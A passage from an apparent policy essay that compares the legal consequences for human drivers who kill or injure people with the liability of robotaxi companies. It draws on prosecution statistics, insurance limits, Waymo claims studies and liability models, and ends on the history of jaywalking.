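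Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose "manufacturer residual liability" for robots that still have a human operator. A careless operator pays for the harm, and a careless victim bears it. If both were careless, the ordinary negligence rules decide between them. If neither was, the maker pays, whether or not the robot had a defect. The expected harm in their model is

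(w × z ÷ r) × p × L

where w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how much the victim does the activity that exposes him to it, r is the maker's spending on research and production, p is the accident probability given both people's care, and L is the loss from an accident. Because r is in the denominator, research keeps reducing harm however much people use the robot. A maker that pays for the remaining accidents goes on investing until the last dollar prevents a dollar of harm.

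The rule gives operators and victims reason to be careful, since they bear the loss if they are careless. But careful people pay nothing for accidents, so they use robots, or expose themselves to robots, too much. A maker that can track use can reduce operators' overuse by charging a fee for each mile or operation. Pedestrians aren't charged such a fee, which is why Guerra and colleagues call their result only second-best. The rule also gives makers a reason to install black boxes and decision logs, because they don't have to pay if they can prove the operator was careless.

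Guerra and colleagues prefer their rule to Shavell's partly because it compensates blameless victims, which gives them a reason to sue. Their main analysis excludes fully automated machines. When there is no operator, as with a robotaxi, their rule makes the maker strictly liable, with a defence if the victim was careless. This is one of the two rules that work in Talley's model.

### Prices, reputation and pedestrians

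The worked example assumes that travellers see each side's liability in the price, but often they won't. A one-cent difference is easy to miss in a fare of $2 a mile, and a robotaxi company trying to win customers may absorb it. Motorists usually pay for insurance by the month or year, so one more trip seems to add nothing to their liability costs. In Shavell's model, if a maker adds its expected liability to the purchase price instead of charging by the mile, the owner will take an extra 1,000 miles of trips worth $100 to him, even though they add $375 to the maker's costs. The liability gap probably affects a company's decision to enter a city more than a passenger's choice of ride.

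Companies also have reasons besides compensation to prevent crashes, such as the fear of losing a permit, as Cruise did. Templeton asks whether the bad publicity from accidents will cost makers more than the liability. Suppose lost business and the risk to its permit cost a maker 0.5 cents for each cent of harm. Even at a 40 per cent liability share, it would save 0.9 cents by installing the 0.6-cent upgrade. This is a fair reply to the claim that matching would make companies careless. But compensation tracks harm more closely than public anger does, because the public reacts most strongly to shocking crashes and may overlook a steady run of minor injuries. Public anger also discourages companies from launching a safer service.

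Pedestrians may change their behaviour too. Talley suggests people will try to "outsmart" self-driving cars, stepping out carelessly because they expect the car to stop. The software's 5 cents of harm a mile could then rise without any fault in its design. Reducing compensation for careless victims discourages this somewhat, though the fear of being hit is surely a much stronger deterrent. A more serious danger is that people learn the habit around cautious self-driving cars and then step out in front of a human driver. That becomes more likely as smaller sensors make driverless cars harder to recognise. In Talley's model, pedestrians who cannot tell the two apart must choose one level of care for both, which will usually be too much for one kind of car and too little for the other.

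## How often drivers who kill are prosecuted

The case for matching AI's consequences to those people face in practice depends on how lenient enforcement against people is, but no American agency seems to keep a national count of how many drivers who kill are prosecuted. When Newsday asked how often prosecutors charge drivers who kill pedestrians or cyclists, New York State's criminal justice agency, the US Department of Justice, and the state and federal transport departments all said they did not track it. Most figures come from journalists and campaign groups, who compiled them from crash reports, court files and news stories.

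### The American counts

Newsday counted at least 135 pedestrians and cyclists killed by drivers in the two counties of suburban Long Island in 2019 and 2020. The district attorneys prosecuted 20 of the drivers, or about 15 per cent. In some of these crashes the driver may have done nothing wrong. The crash data listed an error by the pedestrian or cyclist as a factor in 38 per cent of the crashes, and conditions such as slippery pavement in 13 per cent. Leaving those crashes out raises the prosecution rate to around 30 per cent.

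The choice of denominator matters just as much in California. Drivers killed 434 pedestrians in the five main Bay Area counties over a five-year period around 2010, and 238 of the drivers were at fault, according to *Bay Area drivers face few consequences in pedestrian deaths*, a summary by the radio station KALW of an analysis by the Center for Investigative Reporting. ABC7 News reported from the same analysis that 60 per cent of drivers who were at fault, or whom police suspected of a crime such as hit-and-run, faced no criminal charge. If about 40 per cent of the 238 at-fault drivers were therefore charged, that is roughly 95 drivers, or 22 per cent of the number of deaths.

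For cyclists in the Washington region, the two rates are even further apart. Greater Greater Washington's *Drivers who kill people on bikes often don't get prosecuted* counted 109 fatal bicycle crashes since 1971. The driver was at fault in 32 of them, according to federal records or news reports. Prosecutors charged 15 drivers, which is 14 per cent of all the crashes and 47 per cent of those where the driver was at fault. Montgomery County, Maryland, convicted drivers in eight of nine such cases, while the District of Columbia prosecuted two of ten. Maryland's crashes more often involved drunk or fleeing drivers, whom prosecutors find easier to convict.

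In Minneapolis, St. Paul and their suburbs, 95 pedestrians died between 2010 and 2014. The Star Tribune's *In crashes that kill pedestrians, the majority of drivers don't face charges* (2016) found that prosecutors charged and convicted 28 drivers, most often of a misdemeanour such as speeding or careless driving. Police never found five hit-and-run drivers, but excluding them raises the share of drivers convicted only from 29 to 31 per cent.

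Missing records can make the prosecution rate look lower than it is. WHYY's *Philadelphia drivers rarely prosecuted for crashes that kill pedestrians, cyclists* reported that the city's bicycle coalition looked at 95 deaths from 2017 and 2018 and found felony charges against 16 per cent of the drivers. But the coalition had no information about charges in 46 per cent of the cases. If drivers in those cases were charged with felonies as often as in the rest, the rate would be about 30 per cent.

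The two newest counts found no homicide charges. Streetsblog NYC's *What Is A Life Worth In NYC?* examined the ten New York City crashes in January 2025 that killed a pedestrian and in which police identified the driver. Seven drivers were charged with failing to yield, one of them also with driving without a licence. Courts had decided three of the cases when the article appeared, imposing fines of $50, $200 and $250, with community service, driving classes or both.

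Axios' *How Harris County DA parses crosswalk fatality laws* found that no drivers in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, had faced charges for killing pedestrians in crosswalks. The finding is based on 21 crash reports and court documents, which may not represent 21 deaths. It dates from around January 2025, when many outcomes were still open. Since September 2021, grand juries had twice declined to charge a driver with criminally negligent homicide, and prosecutors had yet to present six more cases.

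The zero is partly due to one office's policy. A Texas law that took effect in 2021 made it a felony to seriously injure or kill a pedestrian who is lawfully in a crosswalk. The district attorney, Sean Teare, preferred to charge deaths as negligent homicide, which carries the same two-year maximum and does not require proof that the victim was crossing lawfully. Prosecutors in other Texas counties used the new law in about half a dozen crosswalk deaths and won at least one conviction.

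| Place and period | Deaths counted | Drivers charged | Charged, all deaths (per cent) | Charged, driver at fault (per cent) | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Island, 2019–20 | 135 pedestrians and cyclists | 20 | 15 | About 30 | Newspaper |
| Bay Area, five years around 2010 | 434 pedestrians | Roughly 95 (estimate) | About 22 | About 40 | Non-profit newsroom |
| Washington region, since 1971 | 109 cyclists | 15 | 14 | 47 | Advocacy website |
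| Twin Cities area, 2010–14 | 95 pedestrians | 28, mostly with misdemeanours | 29 | Unknown | Newspaper |
| Philadelphia, 2017–18 | 95 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | About 15, with felonies | 16, or about 30 of known outcomes | Unknown | Campaign group |
| New York City, January 2025 | 10 pedestrians, driver identified | None with homicide, 7 with failing to yield | 0 for homicide, 70 for any charge | Unknown | Advocacy news site |
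| Harris County crosswalks, September 2021 to about January 2025 | Unclear (21 reports and court documents) | None, with 6 cases pending | 0 so far | Unknown | News site |

An average of these counts would be meaningless because they define charges differently. The Minnesota count includes speeding offences, while the Philadelphia count includes only felonies. Newsday quotes the Philadelphia figure as the share of crashes in which drivers "were charged", without mentioning felonies. The basis for judging fault also varies, since one count relies on state crash data and another partly on news stories.

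The choice of places may also make the record look more lenient than it is. Campaign groups want tougher enforcement, and people tend to start counting after a case has angered them. The Philadelphia coalition began after a driver who hit an 11-year-old boy was not charged. But the charging rates for at-fault drivers could be too high, since police who hear only the driver's account may wrongly blame the victim, and the case is then left out of the at-fault total. Even so, none of the four counts that give a rate for at-fault drivers, or allow one to be estimated for cases with known outcomes, found that prosecutors had brought criminal charges in more than half of the cases.

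### Sober drivers who stay at the scene

Sober drivers who stay at the scene are the closest human comparison to a robotaxi, and they are prosecuted much less often than these rates suggest. In 19 of Long Island's 20 prosecutions, the driver was charged with leaving the scene or with driving after drinking or taking drugs. About 66 of the 135 crashes involved neither victim error nor environmental causes. If all 20 prosecutions came from those 66, removing the 19 drivers leaves 47 crashes and one prosecution, a rate of about 2 per cent. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because a few of the other 46 drivers may also have fled or been drunk and escaped prosecution.

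San Diego County shows a similar pattern among the most serious charges. KPBS found 292 prosecutions for vehicular manslaughter there since 2015. Of these, 185 were felonies, and about 77 per cent of the felonies involved intoxication. Nobody can calculate a prosecution rate from these figures, because no office in the county tracks the deaths that police never refer to a prosecutor.

Prosecutors in the Washington region were less lenient. Six of the 15 drivers they charged had neither fled nor driven drunk, and faced charges for conduct such as distraction, speeding or ignoring a red light. Apart from the nine who had fled or driven drunk, 23 drivers were at fault, and prosecutors charged six of them, or about a quarter.

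Software cannot drive drunk, and the closest a company comes to fleeing the scene is hiding evidence afterwards. If an AI maker were treated as sober drivers are, it would be close to immune from prosecution on Long Island, but noticeably less so in the Washington region. Matching AI to the overall prosecution rate for drivers who kill would be harsher, because drunk and fleeing drivers account for so much of that rate.

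### Why cases fail

Much of the leniency is in the law itself. New York's vehicular manslaughter statute applies only to drivers under the influence of drink or drugs. The main alternative for a sober driver is criminally negligent homicide, which is subject to the "rule of two", an informal doctrine that comes from court decisions and appears in no statute. Prosecutors must show that the driver broke two traffic rules or was negligent in two ways, so speeding or running a red light is not enough on its own.

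Even two driving mistakes that lead to a death may not be enough for a homicide conviction. In 2006 Joseph Gentile drove onto a Brooklyn highway by an exit ramp, facing the wrong way, and tried to make a U-turn across three lanes. He collided with a motorcyclist, who died. Prosecutors won a conviction for criminally negligent homicide, but New York's highest court overturned it in 2009. The judges called the U-turn "not wise" but found that it lacked the necessary moral blameworthiness. They left in place his conviction for reckless driving, which carries a $300 fine for a first offence. A bill in the state legislature would create a crime of "death by vehicle" that requires only one traffic violation, but neither chamber has passed it.

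Other states draw a similar line. In Wyoming, a driver who kills through negligence commits a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in jail and a $2,000 fine, while a reckless or drunk driver faces up to 20 years, according to Wyoming Pathways' *Strengthening Wyoming's Vehicular Homicide Statute* (2026). Legislators often draw this line deliberately. When Minnesota considered a tougher penalty for careless driving that badly injures someone, state senator Scott Newman objected that everybody makes mistakes, and that if ordinary negligence were a crime "all of us would be criminals". For sober drivers, then, enforcement is closer to the written law than the low charging rates suggest, and applying the written criminal law to AI in full might produce few serious convictions.

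For the lesser offences, however, law and practice differ widely. New York City's code makes it an offence to injure a pedestrian who has the right of way, punishable by a fine of up to $250 or 30 days in jail. Police issued about 2,578 summonses under that section in 2023, but only 1.8 per cent of such cases led to a conviction, down from 7.8 per cent in 2016, according to the *New York City Driver Behavior Study*, which the city's transport department published in November 2025. The department attributes the fall partly to the courts' pandemic shutdown and a 2019 change in state law that made prosecutors hand over more evidence, and sooner.

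Prosecutors also blame jurors. Steve Wagstaffe, the district attorney of San Mateo County in the Bay Area, said that jurors picture themselves in the driver's place and think, "There but for the grace of God go I." He declined to prosecute a teacher who hit and killed a six-year-old girl in a crosswalk in 2011, although he agreed that the teacher was at fault. Mark Skeels, a former San Diego prosecutor, told KPBS that most jurors drive every day, consider themselves safe drivers and remember their own near misses as somebody else's fault. Juries were already so reluctant to convict in 1945 that California created a separate crime of vehicular manslaughter, with lighter sentences.

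Conviction rates can't confirm this explanation, because prosecutors who bring only the cases they expect to win would have high rates whether or not jurors were lenient. All 28 drivers charged in the Twin Cities were convicted, as were all 13 in the Washington region whose outcomes are known, and all 12 finished cases on Long Island ended in guilty pleas. The two refusals to indict in Harris County are better evidence, because the grand jurors were ordinary citizens and police had accused both drivers of failing to yield. If sympathy is an important cause, a software company can expect less leniency than a motorist under the same law, since few jurors will identify with a company.

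When the victim dies, prosecutors often have only the driver's account. Carol Wiggins died after a car struck her in a Minnesota crosswalk. The driver said he had not seen her until it was too late. He was not drunk, speeding or using a phone, and it was dark, so the county attorney filed no charge. Another Minnesota driver's van went onto a sidewalk and killed a man. The driver blamed the steering, and prosecutors could not disprove his claim.

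More thorough investigations would fill some of these gaps, but police reserve them for a few cases. Streetsblog NYC's *Hit-and-Run Drivers Injure Thousands* (2019) reported that New York City's collision squad had 26 members and investigated about 150 crashes a year, roughly 5 per cent of those that killed or seriously injured someone.

Many drivers also leave the scene. New York City had 5,699 hit-and-run crashes that caused injury in 2018, and police made 492 arrests, a rate of 8.6 per cent. NYC DOT's study reports the same rate for 2018 and a fall to 3.6 per cent by 2023, which it links to a shortage of officers. Police do much better when someone dies, and identified the driver in just over half of the city's fatal hit-and-runs between 2018 and 2023.

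A hit-and-run driver who is found may still go unprosecuted, because New York law punishes leaving the scene only if the driver knew, or had cause to know, that someone was hurt. Drivers of large trucks often say they felt nothing. A year after a woman drove over a four-year-old girl on a Brooklyn sidewalk, prosecutors had still not charged the driver, although a video showed her car rising and falling. She too said she had not known anyone was hurt. The penalties can also give drivers a reason to flee. Joseph Lentol, then a state legislator, pointed out that a drunk driver who kills someone faces a heavier sentence for the drunkenness than for running away.

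### England and Wales

The law in England and Wales is stricter with sober, careless drivers. Causing death by careless driving has been a crime there since 2008. Driving is careless if it falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. If it falls far below that standard, the crime is causing death by dangerous driving. Cycling UK's *Prosecutors and courts* (2017) explains that the distinction does not depend on the driver's state of mind. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance, a death is also irrelevant to whether the driving was careless or dangerous.

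Prosecutors have used the careless driving charge widely. *Causing death by careless driving 10 years on* (2018), by RoadPeace, a charity for crash victims, reports that they treated 2,072 deaths as the result of careless driving between 2008 and 2017, and brought the charge in 18 per cent of fatal collisions in 2010 and 2012. Some of the drivers in those collisions had probably fled, so the comparison with Long Island's single prosecution is not exact. But the difference is large enough to suggest that low American rates are due in large part to how legislators and judges define the crime, not only to missing witnesses and sympathetic jurors.

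The overall rate looks lower. RoadPeace's *Causing death by driving 2015 factsheet* (2017) reported 1,568 road deaths in England and Wales in 2015 and 414 drivers prosecuted for causing a death, or about 26 prosecutions for every 100 deaths. But the deaths include drivers who killed only themselves, and one prosecuted driver may have killed several people, so the share of culpable drivers who face court must be higher.

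A government answer to Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *Dangerous Driving* (2017) shows that 229 defendants were prosecuted for causing death by dangerous driving in 2016 and 157 were found guilty. Another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Driving Offences*, gives 347 charges for the same crime that year. The figures can differ because the larger one counts offences, and a driver who kills three people may face three charges.

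Dividing the 157 convictions by the 229 prosecutions gives 69 per cent, which is not a reliable conviction rate. The AA's *Drivers in court 2024* quotes an official warning against this calculation, because the database records prosecutions and convictions separately and doesn't follow a defendant from one to the other. A driver prosecuted for dangerous driving in December and convicted of careless driving the following March would appear under different crimes in different years.

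University of Leicester academics carried out a 2025 study for two parliamentary groups, according to *Fatal road crashes report could be a vital step toward meaningful change* (2025) by Leigh Day, a law firm that supported the study. They examined 200 individual cases and found that judges generally followed the sentencing guidelines, but that decisions about which charge to bring might be inconsistent, road.cc reported. The sample cannot show how many drivers were never charged.

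### What convicted drivers receive

Sentences depend heavily on whether the driver was drunk or fled. Of the 28 convicted drivers in the Twin Cities, 14 went to a workhouse, jail or prison. Only nine received more than three months. Eight of them had driven drunk or fled, and the ninth had a medical condition that made driving unsafe. The man who killed Kaynard Gullekson, who was crossing with the light in a wheelchair, received probation and a $300 fine.

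In the Bay Area, four in ten convicted drivers spent one day in jail or none. Convicted drivers in the Washington region received an average sentence of two years and two months, which judges reduced to about 15 months of actual jail time. Four of them served no time. Sentences in San Diego's felony cases were more severe, though roughly half of the 127 cases with known sentences resulted in six years or less.

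Many drivers who kill also keep their licences. KALW reported that over half of convicted Bay Area drivers did not lose theirs even for a day, and ABC7 reported the same for more than 40 per cent of those charged. Records show a suspension in only two of San Diego's misdemeanour cases. Cycling Scotland's *Justice outcomes for road traffic crimes* reports that fewer than a third of drivers convicted of causing a death in Scotland have to retake the driving test, and only 2 per cent receive bans longer than ten years. Taking away a dangerous driver's licence is the closest human equivalent to withdrawing a robotaxi company's permit, and courts seem to do it sparingly.

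Sentences also vary with who died. *Sentencing in Homicide Cases and the Role of Vengeance* (Glaeser and Sacerdote, 2003) used vehicular homicide to test whether American courts punish in order to deter. Murderers may choose their victims, which could give courts a reason to punish attacks on certain people more heavily, but drivers' victims are close to random. If deterrence were the aim, the victim's sex and race should therefore make no difference to a driver's sentence. Drivers who killed women received sentences 56 per cent longer, and those who killed Black victims received sentences 53 per cent shorter.

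Some of the difference might come from features of the crashes that the data do not capture, and the study covers only drivers whom courts sentenced, not the many who were never charged. But the difference is a serious problem for anyone who wants to set AI's penalties by the human average. That average would carry the disparity into the penalty for every death, and copying the sentences victim by victim would let a company pay less when its car killed a Black pedestrian.

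## What injured people collect from drivers and from driverless fleets

When a careless driver is not charged with a crime, compensation is the main remedy the law can still offer the person he hurt. In the United States it nearly always comes from the driver's liability insurance, which covers harm to others up to the policy's limit. The injured person's lawyer sends the insurer medical bills, proof of lost wages and an account of the crash, and the two sides usually settle without a trial. Once the insurer has paid the limit, any further compensation has to come from the driver.

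California and Texas require drivers to carry only $30,000 of liability insurance for each person they injure, and New Hampshire doesn't require any. Many drivers in other states ignore the requirement. The Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025) estimates that 15.4 per cent of American drivers had no insurance in 2023, from 5.7 per cent in Maine to 28.2 per cent in Mississippi. *Uninsured driving climbs as premiums squeeze household budgets* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that uninsured driving is increasing.

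The Insurance Research Council, which insurers support, counts another 18 per cent of drivers as underinsured, up from 10.6 per cent in 2017. Its *Uninsured and Underinsured Motorists* explains that these drivers cause injuries that cost more than their policies will pay. The figure therefore depends on injury costs as well as the cover people buy, and it can rise even if nobody changes policy. The headline figure of one driver in three adds this to the uninsured share, so it is better read as a rough measure of how often insurance doesn't cover the full cost of an injury than as a count of drivers.

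Suppose a driver who is entirely at fault hits a pedestrian, who survives but suffers $1 million in medical costs, lost earnings and reduced quality of life. How much she collects depends mostly on who hit her.

| Who hit her | Who pays | She collects | Share of her loss (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured driver with no assets | Nobody | $0 | 0 |
| Driver with a $30,000 policy | His insurer | $30,000 | 3 |
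| The same driver, when she has $100,000 of underinsured motorist cover | His insurer and hers | $100,000 to $130,000 | 10 to 13 |
| Driver with a $100,000 policy | His insurer | $100,000 | 10 |
| Robotaxi company that accepts or loses the claim | The company or its insurer | $1 million | 100 |

People buy underinsured motorist cover in case they are hurt by someone whose policy is too small. In some states this cover pays on top of the driver's policy, while in others the victim's insurer deducts what the driver's insurer has paid. The sums in the table are before costs. A lawyer who takes a third of a $30,000 settlement leaves the victim $20,000, and her health insurer may claim some of that.

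If the same driver had broken her wrist, causing a $20,000 loss, his policy would have covered all of it. Drivers' insurance compensates people tolerably well for minor injuries but inadequately for the most serious ones.

### Why lawyers stop at the policy limit

Many drivers own something beyond their insurance, such as a house, but injured people rarely collect it. To study why, the law professor Tom Baker interviewed 39 personal injury lawyers in Connecticut in 1999, following 30 similar interviews in Florida, and reported his findings in *Blood Money, New Money, and the Moral Economy of Tort Law* (2001). Some of the lawyers used the term "blood money" for payments out of a defendant's own pocket. Nearly all said they avoided taking it in an ordinary negligence case. One defence lawyer described an unwritten rule that "you take the coverage and you go home".

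The lawyers gave both moral and practical reasons. They thought insurance money was there to pay claims, but that taking a family's house was too harsh a response to a mistake anyone might make. They were more willing to go after a defendant who had done something worse. Most said their clients felt the same, although Baker points out that clients learn from their lawyers what a reasonable client is supposed to want.

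One lawyer described a client who could accept $100,000 from the insurer of a teacher with three children, an old car and no home equity. If she sued for more, the teacher would go bankrupt and keep most of what he had, because Connecticut law protected $75,000 of home equity and most retirement savings from creditors. She would receive the same $100,000 about four years later.

Baker had to search for lawyers who disagreed, and found three on the plaintiffs' side. One asked why people should be able to "immunize" themselves by not buying insurance. Another noted that a court judgment can remain a claim on a house until the owner refinances, and that such claims paid off well when mortgage rates fell. So defendants sometimes have money to collect, but most lawyers don't pursue it.

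The threat of taking a driver's own assets still affects settlements. A driver whose house is at risk wants his insurer to settle within the policy limit, and so does the lawyer defending him. Baker concludes that personal payments are a very small fraction of settlement money, but that the possibility of having to make one pushes everyone towards a deal at or below the limit.

Baker didn't choose the lawyers at random, and he treats the interviews as a record of what lawyers think they do, or want him to think they do. The study is also 25 years old and mostly about one small state. It is better evidence of why the practice exists than of how common it is today. But the incentives it describes come from policy limits, bankruptcy law and the cost of a trial, which all still exist.

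### When the defendant owns the fleet

Almost none of these reasons for stopping early apply to a robotaxi company. Nobody loses a home when the company pays, and it can't plausibly claim to have no money. California requires companies that test or deploy driverless cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. That is more than 160 times the $30,000 an ordinary driver must carry for one injured person. Baker notes that injury lawyers rarely bring a case without an insured defendant or an organisation rich enough to insure itself, and a robotaxi company is usually both.

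States also require more insurance from companies whose drivers are human. New York makes ride-hailing companies such as Uber carry $1.25 million of cover for people hurt by uninsured or underinsured drivers. Wazzan, Klenk and colleagues (2026) argue in a consultancy report, *Analysis of the Economic Effects of New York Statute VTL Article 44-B*, that this far exceeds what most crashes need. They may well be right about most crashes, but high limits exist for unusual cases like that of the woman with the $1 million loss, who would need most of the $1.25 million.

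A driverless car's recordings can quickly show who had the green light. When they show the company at fault, it has good reason to pay before a lawsuit reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The injured person's lawyers could then request test results, earlier incident reports and emails between engineers, and other victims might use whatever they obtained. A trial would also put the crash back in the news. An ordinary motorist has no comparable secrets, so his insurer mainly compares the likely award with the policy limit.

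The company can use the same resources to fight a claim, paying for engineers and years of litigation. A person with a $20,000 injury may not find a lawyer willing to prove a software defect, because doing so could cost more than the claim is worth. The advantage of suing a company is therefore greatest when the injury is serious and the evidence is clear. A driver with ordinary insurance may be the easier defendant when the injury is small or disputed.

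Companies usually ask for confidentiality as part of a settlement because they don't want the sum to become the starting point for the next claim. The injured person gains little from publicity and can often get more money by agreeing. Later victims are worse off, since they may never learn that the company has paid for the same fault before.

The few sums that become public come from unusual cases. Because the crash was notorious, reporters learned that Cruise paid roughly $10 million to the pedestrian its car dragged. A jury verdict, like the one against Tesla in Florida in 2025, becomes public only because the parties failed to settle. Settlements for a sprained neck don't make the news. Averaging the known figures would therefore greatly overstate what a typical victim of a driverless car receives, and the true average can't be worked out from public records.

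### What insurance claims show about fault

Insurers count claims, even if they don't publish individual payments. Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, used those counts to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. They looked at third-party liability claims, made by other people for injury or property damage that they blame on the insured vehicle. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, a 2024 paper, reports their early comparison of Waymo's claims in San Francisco and the Phoenix area with claims against private cars from the same zip codes. Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers.

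That comparison covered only 3.8 million miles, so Waymo's property damage rate is based on about three claims. A later one covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when Waymo was compared with people driving the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking, so newer vehicles and their safety features explain little of the gap.

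The number of injury claims is small. In January 2025, soon after the later study came out, the reporter Bigad Shaban wrote that Waymo expected to pay for injuries in only two past collisions. If those are the study's injury claims, a 92 per cent reduction means human drivers would have had about 25 over the same distance. A fleet that averaged seven claims over that distance would have two or fewer about 3 per cent of the time. Seven would still be 72 per cent below the human figure, so chance could explain some of the gap but not most of it.

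*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) objects that Swiss Re had to estimate how far the insured human drivers travelled. An error in that estimate would change the human claim rate, but human drivers would have had to travel about 12 times the estimated distance for their injury claim rate to match Waymo's. Because the benchmark is built from insured private cars, it also leaves out uninsured drivers, whose victims have no liability insurer to claim from. This omission probably favours human drivers.

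Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) calls the result robust evidence that the company "had no responsibility in the vast majority of the collisions" involving its cars. Claims are better evidence of responsibility than a crash count, because people seldom claim against a car that was standing still when someone hit it. But the absence of a claim doesn't prove the absence of fault. Waymo reports that in 41 per cent of its crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour. Few people would claim for damage that slight, whoever caused it. Others give up or don't know they have a case.

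Payment doesn't prove fault either. Insurers sometimes pay a doubtful claim because fighting it would cost more. Waymo's head of risk and insurance, Tilia Gode, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric" because payouts happen for many reasons besides responsibility. A claim count also shows only how often people ask for money, not whether the payment covered the loss. A driver whose insurer pays $30,000 towards a $1 million injury and a company that pays the whole sum would each have one claim.

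The federal regulator NHTSA had records of about 30 injury crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, and Waymo said that human drivers had caused nearly all of them. In the crash that prompted Shaban's report, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. If Waymo is right about fault, most people injured in a crash with one of its cars have to collect from a human driver, subject to the limits of that driver's insurance.

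### Crash rates and their critics

Crash counts that ignore fault don't depend on who chooses to claim. Waymo builds its human benchmark from police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark leaves out freeways and includes an allowance for unreported injury crashes. Through June 2026, Waymo had 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Seven of its crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with the 93 that the benchmark predicts.

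IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the insurance institute's account of the study by Teoh and colleagues, reports an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The study covered an earlier period than Waymo's and about 50 million miles. Its results for all police-reportable crashes varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable.

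According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. Software can prevent its own errors more easily than other people's, which would explain why injury claims against Waymo fell further than injury crashes did.

The most thorough criticism came before the institute's study. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported in January that independent researchers were unconvinced by the companies' safety claims. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, complained that Waymo controls what it releases and that its cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wanted to know how often remote staff help the cars. Koopman noted that Waymo's cars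 drive about half of their California miles empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt.

The institute's study addresses much of the complaint about independence, though the mileage data still come from Waymo. Waymo's benchmark also excludes freeways, so it doesn't compare slow robotaxis with fast freeway traffic. Koopman's point weakens the figures for all injuries but barely affects the 93 per cent reduction for pedestrians, who are just as exposed to an empty car as to a full one. Remote help matters less to an injured person than to an engineer, because the company should answer for its staff as well as its software. There is now little doubt that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do where those cars operate.

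At the time of Zipper's article, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though the company was not directly responsible for either. American drivers average roughly one death every 80 million miles, or about 1.6 deaths over the same distance. Two is slightly more, but a difference of less than half a death is too small to show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are safer. Waymo accepted that it lacked the mileage for a conclusion about deaths, and Koopman thought reaching one would take about 2 billion miles.

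The average driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone. Brookings cites Koopman's estimate that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

Zipper also warns that cheap robotaxis will lead people to travel more. If the cars are 20 per cent safer but total driving grows by 30 per cent, crashes rise by 4 per cent. At Waymo's 82 per cent reduction, however, driving would have to grow more than fivefold before injury crashes rose. The warning applies mainly to companies with a weaker safety record, or with none that outsiders can check.

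### Should a company pay only what drivers pay?

If a robotaxi company only matched the human record on compensation, it would pay the seriously injured pedestrian about what she would have collected from a driver. With a $30,000 policy as the guide, the other $970,000 would fall on her, her family, her health insurer and the public. That would be hard to defend. The shortfall exists because drivers are often poor and lawyers are reluctant to ruin them, and neither reason applies to the company. People with the worst injuries would also lose the most, since drivers' insurance already covers many minor injuries in full.

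The argument that heavy bills keep safer cars off the road also does little to justify underpayment here. With 92 per cent fewer injury claims, Waymo could pay about 12 times as much per claim as human drivers' insurers do before its total bill per mile reached theirs. If the study overstated the reduction by chance and the true figure is 72 per cent, Waymo could still pay about three and a half times as much. A new company with a weaker record has a better case for help with its costs, but a public subsidy could provide that help without taking the money from injured people.

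Full payment by companies creates an inequality between victims. Two neighbours with the same injuries could collect $1 million and $30,000 because different kinds of car hit them. Cutting the larger payment would not help the neighbour who received less. Raising the legal minimum cover for human drivers would help her, but it could increase premiums and so lead more people to drive uninsured. Dale Porfilio, the council's president, warns that the rise in underinsured claims will increase premiums and may have the same result. Requiring people to carry more cover for their own injuries would avoid relying on the other driver's insurance, but potential victims would then pay for protection against someone else's carelessness.

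AI liability should match human liability in how courts measure a loss. Damages for a broken leg should be the same whether a person or a computer was driving, and a pedestrian who was 30 per cent at fault should lose 30 per cent of her award in either case. A company should not owe more because it is wealthy, though its wealth is a reason to expect it to pay in full. This approach applies existing law to AI, and departs from the human record only where drivers fail to pay what they legally owe.

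## Tickets for jaywalkers, drivers and driverless cars

When a jury reduces a pedestrian's compensation for her share of the fault, the reduction depends largely on where and when she crossed. In most American states, pedestrians must give way to cars when they cross outside a crosswalk, and they break the traffic code if they cross against the signal. People call both kinds of crossing jaywalking. The offence is about a century old, and the car industry did much to create it.

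### How walkers came to share the blame

*Fighting Traffic* (2008), by the historian Peter Norton, describes how Americans before the 1920s could generally walk anywhere in a city street, and how newspapers treated motorists who killed people as villains. Cities held parades and put up monuments for children killed by cars. In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require every car to have a device limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned hard against the proposal and won the vote, but the industry was scared enough to organise.

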